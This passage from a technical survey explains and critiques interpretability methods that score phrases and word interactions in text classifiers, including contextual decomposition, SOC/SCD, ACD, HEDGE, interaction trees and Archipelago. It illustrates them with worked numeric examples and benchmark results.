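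*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for finding circuits and includes CD for transformers among the library's six best-tested methods. The method runs on the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, among others, and doesn't need pairs of contrasting prompts. Two of its rules, for rotary position embeddings and for the gated feed-forward layers of recent models, are approximations. Rotary position embeddings encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. Gated feed-forward layers multiply two transformed copies of their input entry by entry, which produces the same mixed products as the gates of an LSTM, and a rule again has to assign each product to β or γ.

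## Scoring a phrase independently of the sentence around it

CD measures the interaction between "never" and "fails" by subtracting the scores of the two words from the score of the phrase. The difference equals the combination's own contribution only if neither word's score includes the effect of the other word. Jin and colleagues showed that CD's scores don't meet this condition and proposed two methods, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) and Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), that replace the surrounding words with other plausible ones.

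Two proposed requirements for phrase scores are non-additivity and context independence. Non-additivity means that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. Without it, every interaction would be zero, as with SHAP and LIME. Context independence means that a phrase's score doesn't depend on the words around it.

### Why non-additivity is not enough

Occlusion hides a phrase in the full sentence and records how far the score falls. In the invented example, the score was 0 with neither word, −1 with "never" alone, −1.5 with "fails" alone and 2 with both. Occlusion therefore gives 3.5 for "never", 3 for "fails" and 2 for the two together. These scores are non-additive, but subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score gives 2 − 3.5 − 3 = −4.5, whereas the discrete derivative is +4.5.

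The sign flips for any pair of words, whatever the numbers. Occlusion scores "never" while "fails" is present, so each word's score already includes the full interaction, and the subtraction removes it twice. Scoring each word with the other absent gives the right answer:

[f(both) − f(neither)] − [f("never") − f(neither)] − [f("fails") − f(neither)] = 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5.

Jin and colleagues derive context independence from this form of the discrete derivative, which strictly requires only that the two parts be scored separately from each other. They also exclude the rest of the sentence, so that scores can build up from single words to the full text.

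### Where the context enters CD

In terms of β and γ, CD's rule for an activation function σ is the average of two differences:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta)-\sigma(0)\big]$$

The first bracket contains γ, and when CD scores "never", γ includes "fails". In the earlier tanh example, with β = 1 and γ = −0.5, the phrase's share was 0.84. With the same β, the share falls to 0.60 if γ = 0.5 and to 0.40 if γ = 2.

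In an LSTM, the surrounding words can also affect the phrase's score through the output gate. CD multiplies β by the whole gate, which depends on every word read so far. The newer rules by Singh and colleagues, called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), apply ReLU to β alone, so γ can't affect β through that function. But they divide each bias between β and γ in proportion to their sizes, so γ still affects the phrase's share.

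### Replacing the neighbours

Jin and colleagues define the N-context independent importance of a phrase p as the change in the model's output when the phrase is masked, averaged over the words that could stand within N places of it:

$$\phi_N(p)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat c\,\sim\,P(\hat c\,\mid\,p,\,r)}\big[f(p,\hat c,r)-f(\text{pad},\hat c,r)\big]$$

Here ĉ is a set of replacement neighbours, r is the part of the sentence beyond them, and "pad" stands for the neutral tokens that replace the phrase. f is still the model's score, but its input can now contain words that were not in the original text. If N is large enough to cover the whole sentence, r is empty and the score depends only on the phrase.

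SOC estimates this average in four steps:

1. Remove up to N words on each side of the phrase.
2. Draw K sets of replacements from a language model that has learned from the classifier's training texts.
3. For each set, run the classifier once with the phrase and once with padding in its place, and record the difference.
4. Average the K differences.

Take "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress", with N = 1. The language model redraws "never" and "to". Suppose that it produces "to" again each time and four different words before "fails". With invented scores, the calculation is:

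| Text with new neighbours | Score | Score with "fails" masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her acting often fails to impress | −1.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
| Her acting sometimes fails to impress | −1.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| Her acting rarely fails to impress | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Her acting just fails to impress | −1.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

The average is −0.9, so SOC marks "fails" as negative, while occlusion in the original sentence gives it +3. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices also average over contexts, but they create those contexts only by keeping or hiding the sentence's own words.

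The code for the two methods, INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), includes sample output for a film review. "Best" scores 0.829, "film" 0.095 and "best film" 0.806. The interaction is −0.12 because the phrase scores 0.12 less than the sum of its words' separate scores.

An interaction computed this way only approximates the discrete derivative, which uses the same context in all four terms. A language model generates different neighbours for "never", "fails" and "never fails", so the three SOC scores average over different contexts. N also has to be at least the length of the phrases being combined, or part of one phrase stays in place while SOC scores the other.

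### Sampling inside the network

SCD applies the same idea to each activation function. It runs the classifier on the K texts with new neighbours and records the input h that each activation function receives. It then decomposes the original text, using the recorded inputs in place of CD's average of two differences:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\sigma(h)-\sigma(h-\beta)\big]$$

Suppose a phrase contributes β = 1 to the input of a tanh, and the other words contribute −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2 in four sampled texts. Adding the phrase raises the tanh's output by 0.92, 0.76, 0.44 and 0.03. The phrase's share is the average of these, 0.54, whatever words surround it in the original sentence.

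INK Lab's code adds the actual sentence to the contexts it averages over, so a little of the original context remains. At LSTM gates, the 2018 rules assign every product of the phrase with other words to γ, but the code averages these products over the same contexts and assigns the result to β.

SOC needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. SCD needs the weights and a rule for each operation, as CD does.

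### What the sampling costs

Jin and colleagues used K = 20 samples and N = 10 neighbouring words. SOC runs the classifier twice for each sample, so a phrase takes 40 queries and an interaction between two phrases takes 120. CD needs the equivalent of about three queries. Scoring all 820 unbroken phrases of a 40-word review with SOC takes 32,800 queries, or five and a half minutes at 100 queries a second. Scoring the 79 nodes of a binary parse tree of the same review takes 3,160. SCD needs 20 ordinary runs and one decomposition per phrase.

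The number of neighbours affects only how much computation the language model does, not the number of queries. The language model in these experiments was a small LSTM.

### Results on film reviews

The main test used SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM and fine-tuned a BERT model without the treebank's phrase labels, then compared each method's phrase scores with those labels. The comparison included direct feeding, which runs the model on the phrase alone and uses its output as the score. It also included GradSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. The correlations were:

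| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| Direct feeding | 0.489 | 0.559 |
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.490 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| CD | 0.307 | 0.473 |

On BERT, SOC clearly has the highest correlation, and both sampling methods reach about twice CD's correlation. On the LSTM, the top four methods are within 0.03 of one another, and feeding the model just the phrase does better than CD.

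The CD figures can't be compared directly with those of Murdoch and colleagues, who used a different and more accurate LSTM. The LSTM here classified 82% of reviews correctly, and CD's word scores on it correlated with a linear model's coefficients at 0.623, lower than in the 2018 test.

These correlations are also weak evidence of how well a method finds interactions. GradSHAP scores a phrase as the sum of its words' scores, so it finds no interactions, yet its correlation on BERT is within 0.003 of SCD's. Most phrases in film reviews apparently have a sentiment close to the sum of their words' sentiments. The labels also describe what a phrase means to people, which favours methods that ignore the surrounding sentence.

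To test whether SOC does well only because averaging removes noise, Jin and colleagues averaged every method's scores for the same word over all 2,210 test reviews. This raised CD's correlation with the linear model's coefficients on BERT from 0.233 to 0.364, still far below SOC's 0.628. Averaging CD's scores afterwards therefore helps less than changing the context before computing them.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) repeated the phrase test on another BERT model, using only each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores. SOC reached 0.794 and SCD 0.742. Adding up the word scores from integrated gradients gave 0.737, so a purely additive method again nearly matched SCD. The paper's own method, ArchAttribute, did best with 0.836. It scores the text with every word outside the phrase replaced by an underscore, then subtracts the score of a text of only underscores. This takes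 two queries per phrase, and the second is the same for every phrase in a text.

### When fragments mislead

If direct feeding works so well with so little computation, sampling is only justified for models that behave oddly on fragments. To demonstrate the risk, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual reviews and also on isolated words with reversed labels. It classified reviews as accurately as before, but the correlation between direct feeding's word scores and the linear model's coefficients fell from 0.68 to −0.38. The correlation between its phrase scores and the human labels fell from 0.559 to 0.09. The correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

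This model was designed to fail, but ordinary models can have the same weakness. On TACRED, the relation dataset where CD's word scores for BERT had failed, direct feeding's word scores for BERT had a correlation of only 0.199 with the linear model, compared with 0.798 for SOC. Plain occlusion reached 0.765, so most of SOC's gain over direct feeding on this dataset came from keeping the sentence nearly complete rather than from sampling new neighbours.

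SOC still produces some unnatural inputs because it replaces the phrase with padding. If the phrase is long, most of the text may be blank. Jin and colleagues suggest sampling replacements for the phrase too, but found no evidence that this improves the scores.

### Sampling settings and human rankings

Drawing new neighbours gave better correlations than replacing them with padding, and more samples generally helped. Increasing N helped at first, then made little difference. Jin and colleagues conclude that words rarely interact with distant words, but add that the quality of the language model may also limit the results. The test can't establish how often distant words interact, because it compares scores with labels for the phrase alone, and an interaction with a distant word would not improve that match.

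They also asked people to rank four explanations of a prediction by how much each would make them trust the model. For BERT on SST-2, SOC ranked highest, significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked highest, ahead of CD and direct feeding (p < 10⁻⁶). The rankings measure how convincing people find an explanation, which may still describe the model inaccurately.

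### What the average can miss

An average over contexts describes what a phrase usually does, which may differ from what it does in a given sentence. With N = 10, scoring a word in the middle of a 20-word review replaces all the other words. The −0.9 for "fails" correctly summarises the four sampled sentences, but it does not show that "fails" contributes to praise in the original.

*Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) includes an example that appears to show this happening. A BERT classifier wrongly labels "Ann is in the kitchen" as misogynous. Deleting "Ann" lowers the predicted probability by 40 percentage points, and deleting "kitchen" lowers it by 24. SHAP scores both words at 0.27, but SOC scores "Ann" at 0.28 and "kitchen" at only 0.07. When the name is "David", deleting "kitchen" lowers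 the probability by 7 points. "Kitchen" seems to matter mainly beside a woman's name, and SOC's sampling can replace that name.

The classifier also mislabels "You are a smart woman", and SOC correctly identifies "woman" as the cause. Attanasio and colleagues recommend both SHAP and SOC for such classifiers, though their evidence is a few worked examples.

A tree of phrases restores some of the lost context. "Fails" gets a negative score at the bottom, "never fails" gets a positive one above it, and the difference shows the effect of "never". The user can also hold chosen words fixed during sampling, as Jin and colleagues do with "not" when they score "very" and "interesting" in "not very interesting", but has to know in advance which context matters.

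Some purposes call for an average over contexts. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used SOC on BERT classifiers that treated names of social groups, such as "muslim", as signs of hate speech in any context. They averaged each word's SOC score over a test set to find the bias. To reduce it, they retrained the classifier with a penalty on the squared SOC scores of 25 such words. The penalty applies to the effect of a name by itself, but not to its effect in combination with other words.

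They tested the result on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention these groups and presumably contain no hate speech. F1, which combines precision and recall, measured how well the classifier still detected hate speech on the social network Gab:

| Training | Articles classified correctly | F1 on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.8% | 67.9 |
| Group names removed from the text | 89.8% | 63.4 |
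| Penalty on occlusion scores | 89.4% | 64.1 |
| Weak penalty on SOC scores | 83.2% | 69.5 |
| Strong penalty on SOC scores | 90.1% | 66.7 |

With the strong penalty, SOC matches plain occlusion on the articles and detects hate speech somewhat better. The F1 scores varied by one to three points between training runs, so the advantage from sampling is modest.

SOC and SCD score only the phrases they are given, and the words in each phrase must be adjacent. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) therefore classes them, along with CD, as attribution methods that do not detect interactions. The restriction to adjacent words matters even in film reviews. In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of "courage" and "is inspiring", which belong together but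 are separated in the sentence. Their method for grouping words identified influential words better when it could join non-adjacent words, both on SST-2 and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

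## Building a tree of phrases

CD, SOC and SCD score whichever phrase the user picks, but a 40-word review has 820 phrases of consecutive words, too many to read through. A hierarchical explanation arranges some of them in a tree, with single words at the bottom, the full text at the top, and a score at every node. A binary tree over 40 words has only 39 nodes above the words.

The methods below derive the shape of the tree from the model's scores, either by merging words from the bottom up or by splitting the text from the top down. A grammatical parse can also supply the shape, but that shape reflects the sentence's grammar regardless of how the model processes the sentence.

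### Merging words

ACD, by Singh and colleagues, merges. It keeps a priority queue, a list from which the highest entry always comes out first, and works as follows:

1. Score every word with CD and put it in the queue.
2. Take out the entry with the highest priority, along with any others close to it, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each phrase just added by the word on its left and by the word on its right. Put both candidates in the queue, each with a priority equal to its own CD score minus the score of the phrase it grew from.
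4. Repeat until the tree includes every word.

A parameter k defines "close". Singh and colleagues set k to 90 for text, which seems to mean at least 90% of the top priority, although their pseudocode refers to a percentile.

Take the three-word review "not very good", with these invented scores for positive sentiment:

| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "very" | 0.2 |
| "good" | 1.0 |
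| "not very" | −0.6 |
| "not … good" | −1.2 |
| "very good" | 2.0 |
| "not very good" | −1.5 |

"Good" comes out of the queue first. Its only possible extension is "very good", which has a priority of 2 − 1 = 1 and comes out next. Extending "very good" to the full review, "not very good", has a priority of −1.5 − 2 = −3.5, so "very" and "not" come out first, as single words. Every word is now in the tree, and the full review goes on top. The tree shows "good" at 1, "very good" at 2 and "not very good" at −1.5, so the reader can see that adding "not" reverses the sign.

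Singh and colleagues call the priority an interaction score, but it also includes the added word's own score. When "very" is added to "good", the priority is 1, of which 0.2 comes from "very" alone and 0.8 from the interaction. Adding "superb" to a neutral "film" therefore gets a high priority even if the two words don't interact.

An ACD tree is also specific to one class. If we reversed the same scores to measure negative sentiment, the rule would start from "not" and build "not very" before the full review.

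In the worst case, ACD scores every contiguous phrase, which takes 820 decompositions for a 40-word review. The clustering doesn't depend on CD. Jin and colleagues applied the clustering to their own phrase scores to build trees for TACRED sentences.

In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, an LSTM wrongly classified a negative SST review as positive, and the tree helped locate the error. It correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The incorrect positive score appeared only where the two phrases joined, so the error lay in how the LSTM combined them.

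### The human studies of ACD

Eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course compared ACD with CD, integrated gradients and occlusion. In the first task, they used explanations of two predictions to pick the more accurate of two models. Each model got a different one of the two predictions right, so the students couldn't choose by counting correct answers. For film reviews, the weaker model was the same LSTM with 25% of its weights shuffled, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each student made 36 comparisons, three for each method on each of three datasets, two of which contained images.

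On film reviews, the students did better than guessing only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not. ACD gets its scores from CD, so the experiment doesn't show that the tree itself helped. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the students beat guessing only with ACD, but its leads over the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. Each result is based on 33 answers, three from each of the eleven students.

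In the second task, the students ranked the four explanations of a correct prediction by how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than the other three on film reviews and ImageNet (p < 0.005). This is better evidence for the tree because ACD beat CD, but the rankings measure only how much people like an explanation.

### Cutting the text

HEDGE, short for Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation, starts from the full text and cuts it until only words remain. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, choose each cut by solving

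$$\min_{g\in P}\;\min_{g=a\,|\,b}\;\phi(a,b\mid P)$$

P is the current division of the text into spans. The inner minimum gives the point in a span g where the interaction φ between the left part a and the right part b is smallest, and the outer minimum determines which span to cut. After n − 1 cuts, each of the n words is its own span.

φ is the Shapley interaction index, with whole spans as its features and the model's probability for the class it predicted as the score f. To keep the number of contexts small, HEDGE varies only m neighbouring spans, with m = 2 in the experiments. With one neighbour on each side there are four contexts. The context with both neighbours and the context with neither get a weight of 1/3 each, and the two contexts with a single neighbour get 1/6 each. Each context takes four scores, so evaluating one possible cut takes up to 16 queries. HEDGE evaluates at most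 n(n − 1)/2 cuts, which for 40 words means up to 12,480 queries, and fewer if it stores scores for reuse.

The table's scores stand in for probabilities here, and their signs flip because the predicted class for "not very good" is negative. The interaction across a cut after "not" is 1.5 − 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 3.0, and across a cut after "very" it is 1.5 − 0.6 + 1 + 0 = 1.9. HEDGE therefore cuts after "very", where the interaction is weaker. Within "not very", the two words have an interaction of 0.3 when "good" is hidden and 1.3 when it is present, or 0.8 on average. HEDGE's tree contains "not very" where ACD's contains "very good", although both started from the same scores.

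HEDGE scores each span g by running the model on that span alone, with padding everywhere else:

$$\psi(g)=f_{\hat y}(g)-\max_{y\ne\hat y}f_y(g)$$

This score is the probability of the predicted class ŷ minus that of the strongest alternative. It takes one query per span and doesn't depend on the surrounding words, but it fails if the model behaves oddly on fragments, as happened when Jin and colleagues tested feeding spans directly to the model.

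Chen and colleagues also tried building trees by merging from the bottom up, using the same interaction measure, but got worse results. In their one worked example, the review "a waste of good performance", merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the very top, whereas cutting kept "waste of good" together as a phrase and gave it the highest score. They suggest that merging does worse because there are more features at the bottom, which makes the approximate interactions less accurate, and early errors carry upward.

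### What the HEDGE results measure

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on SST and on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. They explained an LSTM, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), which examines windows of three to five words. The main measure was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC): delete the highest-scoring words and average the drop in the predicted class's probability. With 20% of the words deleted, the results were:

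| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, CNN | SST, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |

HEDGE leads in every column, mostly by small margins. However, the test used only the word scores at the bottom of the tree, which come from ψ, so HEDGE would have the same AOPC if it had made its cuts at random.

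The cohesion score tests a phrase by removing the words of the highest-scoring span, putting them back at random positions and recording how far the predicted probability falls, averaged over 100 shuffles. For the LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, against 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD. These differences are small, and the measure doesn't correct for span length, even though shuffling a longer span disturbs more of the sentence. For BERT, HEDGE scored 0.124 and 0.103, so BERT depends more on word order in these phrases than the LSTM does.

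Nine crowd workers also guessed the LSTM's prediction for 100 IMDB reviews after seeing only each method's top word or phrase, which had at most five words. They guessed correctly for 89% of the reviews with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD. HEDGE has an advantage because ψ favours phrases that the model classifies confidently on their own, and such phrases are likely to be clear to people too. HEDGE's figure fell to 75% for BERT, the most accurate of the three models.

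### The missing link between "never" and "fails"

HEDGE has also produced trees for a real review, "It never fails to engage us", which BERT correctly classifies as positive and an LSTM gets wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, BERT captures the interaction between "never" and "fails" and the LSTM misses it. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) describe the HEDGE and ACD trees for the LSTM. HEDGE first separates "it never" from "fails to engage us", while ACD joins "fails" to "to". They conclude that HEDGE reveals the missed interaction and ACD does not.

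The first cut is weaker evidence than it looks because HEDGE minimises the signed interaction, not its absolute value. Suppose the LSTM gives a probability for "negative" of 0.9 on "fails to engage us", 0.6 on "it never", 0.5 on a blank text and 0.7 on the full review. Adding "it never" then lowers the negative probability from 0.9 to 0.7, so the LSTM has partly learned the negation. The interaction is 0.7 − 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.3, so HEDGE would cut there before cutting between parts that don't interact. An early cut can therefore mean either that two parts don't interact or that they interact strongly against the prediction. Readers can distinguish these cases from the four scores behind the cut, but not from the shape of the tree.

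ACD's tree isn't clearly wrong either. If the LSTM treats "never" and "fails" separately, the tree can reasonably join "fails" to another word first.

### Trees that ignore the sign

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* that HEDGE overlooks interactions in which two groups of words reduce each other's contribution, as redundant words do, because it doesn't take the absolute value of the interaction score.

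*Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) had already tested HEDGE on 2,048 logical functions of eleven inputs, where the correct groups are known. Half of the functions are true if every input in at least one group is on, so inputs in the same group reinforce each other. The other half are true if every group has at least one input on, so inputs in the same group are redundant. HEDGE recovered 99.8% of the groups in the first half and none in the second.

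Their own method, the interaction tree, recovered 96.6% and 98.9%. It starts from the interaction benefit of a group S:

$$B(S)=\phi([S])-\sum_{i\in S}\phi(i)$$

Here φ([S]) is the Shapley value of the group when its words are always kept or hidden together, and φ(i) is the Shapley value of one word when the rest of the group is absent. For two words on their own, such as "never fails", B equals the discrete derivative. Subtracting the benefits within a and within b from that of the combined group leaves B_ab, the interaction between the two. The method then computes a density for each adjacent pair:

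$$r(a,b)=\frac{|B_{ab}|}{|B_{ab}|+|B_{a'a}|+|B_{bb'}|+|\phi_a|+|\phi_b|}$$

where a′ and b′ are the neighbours on either side. The pair with the highest density merges, and the process repeats. Because of the absolute values, redundant words can merge as easily as words that reinforce each other.

Building the tree takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues found that the Shapley values became stable at around 1,000 samples. If each sample takes two queries, computing the three values for one pair of words takes about 6,000 queries, and the first round of merging in a 40-word review takes over 200,000.

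Interaction trees had higher cohesion scores than a reimplementation of HEDGE on all five networks, but the difference on BERT was small (0.037 versus 0.033). The same reimplementation scored 0.004 on an LSTM, while Chen and colleagues reported 0.020 for theirs, so differences between implementations can be larger than differences between methods.

### Joining words that are not neighbours

ACD, HEDGE and interaction trees require every phrase to be an unbroken stretch of text. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues checked how often a non-adjacent pair had a higher density than the pair their method merged. Over the first five merges on SST-2, this happened in at most 3% of cases for BERT but in 6% to 19% for an LSTM. The comparison favours adjacent pairs, though, because the denominator of the density includes four interactions with neighbours for a non-adjacent pair and only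 two for an adjacent pair.

Ju and colleagues dropped the requirement that phrases be unbroken. They give an example from MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that a buffet is available, and the second says that a place has a buffet. The key combination is "available" in the first with "has a" in the second, and a tree of unbroken phrases can't join them without including everything in between.

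Their method works with any marginal attribution method A. The interaction between two groups is the change in each one's score when the other is removed:

$$\phi_{ij}=|A(g_i)-A^{-g_j}(g_i)|+|A(g_j)-A^{-g_i}(g_j)|$$

At each step, the two groups with the largest interaction merge, wherever they are in the text. If A is leave-one-out, both terms equal the absolute discrete derivative with all other words present. This derivative measures the interaction in the actual sentence, while HEDGE averages the interaction over masked contexts.

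The first step compares every pair of words, and each later step compares the new group with all the others. This requires about n² interactions and 3n² queries. Storing results roughly halves the number of queries, to about 2,400 for a 40-word review and 1.5 million for a 1,000-word document. The version based on LIME reuses one set of 2,000 masked texts, so longer texts don't need more queries, but it has to fit many linear functions. Ju and colleagues limited it to ten layers.

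They tested both versions on two BERT models, one for SST-2 and one for MNLI. The average AOPC over eight settings was 0.685 with LIME as the base and 0.636 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.547 for HEDGE and 0.479 for ACD. Unlike the test by Chen and colleagues, this one removed whole groups, so its results depend on the tree. Randomly merged groups did slightly better than single words on SST-2 and almost no better on MNLI, which suggests that the choice of groups matters more in the harder task.

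Ordinary LIME, with no tree, averaged 0.625, well above HEDGE and almost as high as the leave-one-out tree. On SST-2 with 20% of words deleted, it scored 0.558, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 0.134 for LIME on BERT. HEDGE's large advantage over LIME on BERT therefore did not appear in a second implementation. Ju and colleagues also warn that AOPC favours methods that score words by erasing them. For the LIME version of the tree, they reported the best layer, though they also gave ordinary LIME the best of ten runs. They did no human study. Scattered groups are hard to draw, so their display lists only the newly merged group at each step.

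### Adding grammar and meaning

The Poincaré explanation method, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, also allows non-adjacent groups and aims for speed. It projects BERT's word vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved space with room for the branches of a tree to spread out. PE trains two projections. One places texts near a point that represents their label, and the other makes distances between words match distances in a grammatical parse. The cost of joining words j and j′ is then

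$$e_{jj'}=-\tilde\phi(j\vee j')+\alpha_1\,d_{\text{meaning}}(j,j')+\tfrac{\alpha_2}{2}\,(\text{depth}_j+\text{depth}_{j'})$$

The first term is the contribution of the joined group, which PE measures by leaving words out instead of sampling Shapley values. The second is the distance between the words in the first projection, and the third uses their depth in the parse. PE merges the lowest-scoring pairs first, much as standard algorithms build a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points.

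On Yelp reviews, PE built a tree in 2.2 seconds on average. The two versions of the method by Ju and colleagues took 16.2 and 20.4 seconds. HEDGE, an older method, took 70.3 seconds even though it is restricted to unbroken phrases. PE also had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, it scored 0.352 after 20% of the words were deleted, compared with 0.195 for the next best method.

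The comparison has a weakness in its baselines. On Rotten Tomatoes, HEDGE scored 0.134 and the leave-one-out method by Ju and colleagues scored 0.117. On SST-2, which draws on the same collection of reviews, earlier papers had reported 0.44 to 0.48 for HEDGE and 0.563 for the leave-one-out method, also with BERT. PE's score of 0.352 is below all of these earlier SST-2 scores.

PE's cost formula also doesn't subtract the separate contributions of the two words. Two strong words can merge first even if their effects simply add up, so the tree doesn't necessarily show interactions. The grammatical term favours grammatical groups, which may make the tree easier to read but a less accurate description of the model if the model's interactions follow grammar only loosely. That seems to be the case for BERT on SST-2, where the trees built by Zhang and colleagues matched parse trees at 17.7 on a 100-point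 scale, barely above the 16.3 for random trees.

The table compares the methods for a text of n words. The figures for HEDGE assume two neighbours and no reuse of scores.

| Method | Direction | Permitted groups | Model runs | Main evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | bottom-up | unbroken phrases | up to n(n + 1)/2 decompositions | people choose the better model and rank their trust |
| HEDGE | top-down | unbroken phrases | up to about 8n² queries | AOPC, cohesion, people guess the prediction |
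| Interaction trees | bottom-up | unbroken phrases | about 6,000 queries per pair of words | known logical functions, cohesion |
| Ju and colleagues, leave-one-out | bottom-up | any words | about 3n² queries, half with reuse | AOPC |
| Ju and colleagues, LIME | bottom-up | any words | 2,000 queries | AOPC |
| PE | bottom-up | any words | on the order of n² | AOPC, seconds per text |

### What a tree leaves out

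Even a tree that allows scattered groups cannot contain two groups that partly overlap, because any two groups in a tree are either separate or one lies inside the other. In "It never bores or disappoints", "never" reverses both "bores" and "disappoints", which makes two interactions that share a word. A tree can contain "never … bores" or "never … disappoints" but not both. If it contains the first, the second appears only as part of a larger group, where its effect mixes with any interaction between "bores" and "disappoints". A 40-word text has 780 pairs of words, but a binary tree can include at most 20 of them as separate nodes.

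All these methods are also greedy, meaning they never revise a merge or a cut. Once "never" has joined "bores", no later step can separate them to form a better group.

Finally, the methods produce a tree for every text, even if the model only adds up word scores and no words interact. The merges then depend on ties, noise or, in ACD and PE, the sizes of the individual scores. Readers need the interaction score to tell whether two groups interact, but a coloured tree of phrase scores usually doesn't show it.

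## Testing every pair or group of words by masking

Some methods list candidate groups of words, mask their words and measure each group's interaction separately. The words in a group needn't be neighbours. In "It never bores or disappoints", testing pairs this way can find both the interaction between "never" and "bores" and the one between "never" and "disappoints", while a tree can represent only one of them. The number of queries depends on how many contexts the method uses for each group and how large the groups can be.

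### Two contexts for each pair

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu present in *How does this interaction affect me?*, has two parts: ArchDetect finds interactions and ArchAttribute scores them. ArchDetect computes the discrete derivative of a pair in only two of its 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, where n is the number of words. In one, all the other words are present, and in the other, they are all masked. The strength of the interaction is the average of the two squares:

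$$\omega_{ij}=\tfrac12\Big(\big[\Delta_{ij}f(\text{all other words})\big]^2+\big[\Delta_{ij}f(\varnothing)\big]^2\Big)$$

If "never fails" has an interaction of 4.5 in both contexts, its strength is 20.25. Squaring prevents interactions of opposite sign from cancelling, but it also discards the sign, so redundant words look the same as words that reinforce each other.

Most of the scores serve many pairs. For the first context, ArchDetect needs the score of the full text, of the n texts with one word hidden, and of the n(n − 1)/2 texts with two words hidden. The second context needs the same number of scores, for texts that keep no words, one word or two words. The total is

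$$2\left(1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right)=n^2+n+2$$

Tsang and colleagues state only that the number of queries grows with n². By this count, a 100-word text takes 10,102 queries, or under two minutes at 100 queries a second. A 1,000-word text takes just over a million, or nearly three hours.

ArchDetect then takes the strongest pairs (the top three in the film-review examples) and merges any that share a word. Its final groups therefore never overlap, like the separate branches of a tree. It merges pairs because an interaction among several words also produces an interaction between any two of them, so overlapping pairs may be parts of a larger interaction. But "never" can interact with "bores" and with "disappoints" without any three-way interaction, and ArchDetect would still merge the three words.

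The full-text context helps with large groups. Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on artificial functions of 40 features, including one with two AND terms of 20 features each. ArchDetect ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. Four other methods, including sampled versions of the Shapley and Shapley-Taylor indices, did no better than chance. A mask that keeps each feature with probability one half keeps all of a given set of 20 about once in a million tries, but the full text always contains them all. The test favors ArchDetect because Tsang and colleagues chose the functions to match its two contexts.

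### What two contexts miss

Suppose a review contains five words of praise, and a classifier gives it a score of 1 if at least three of them remain and 0 otherwise. For any pair of these words in the full text, the four scores come from texts with five, four, four and three words of praise, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. When all the other words are masked, the texts have two, one, one and no words of praise, and the interaction is again 0. ArchDetect therefore detects no interaction in any of the ten pairs, even though the classifier can't be written as a sum of word scores.

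The pair interacts only in the contexts between the two extremes, where one or two of the other three words remain. If one remains, the interaction is 1, because both words in the pair are needed to bring the count to three. If two remain, the interaction is −1, because either word in the pair is enough. These cases make up six of the eight contexts, so the squared interaction averaged over all eight would be 0.75.

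Tsang and colleagues justify skipping such contexts by assuming that interactions among more than three features don't depend on a mixture of present and masked words. They argue that a blank token has no meaning, so it shouldn't combine with real words in any special way. But this classifier counts how many words are left, so the blanks matter even though they have no meaning.

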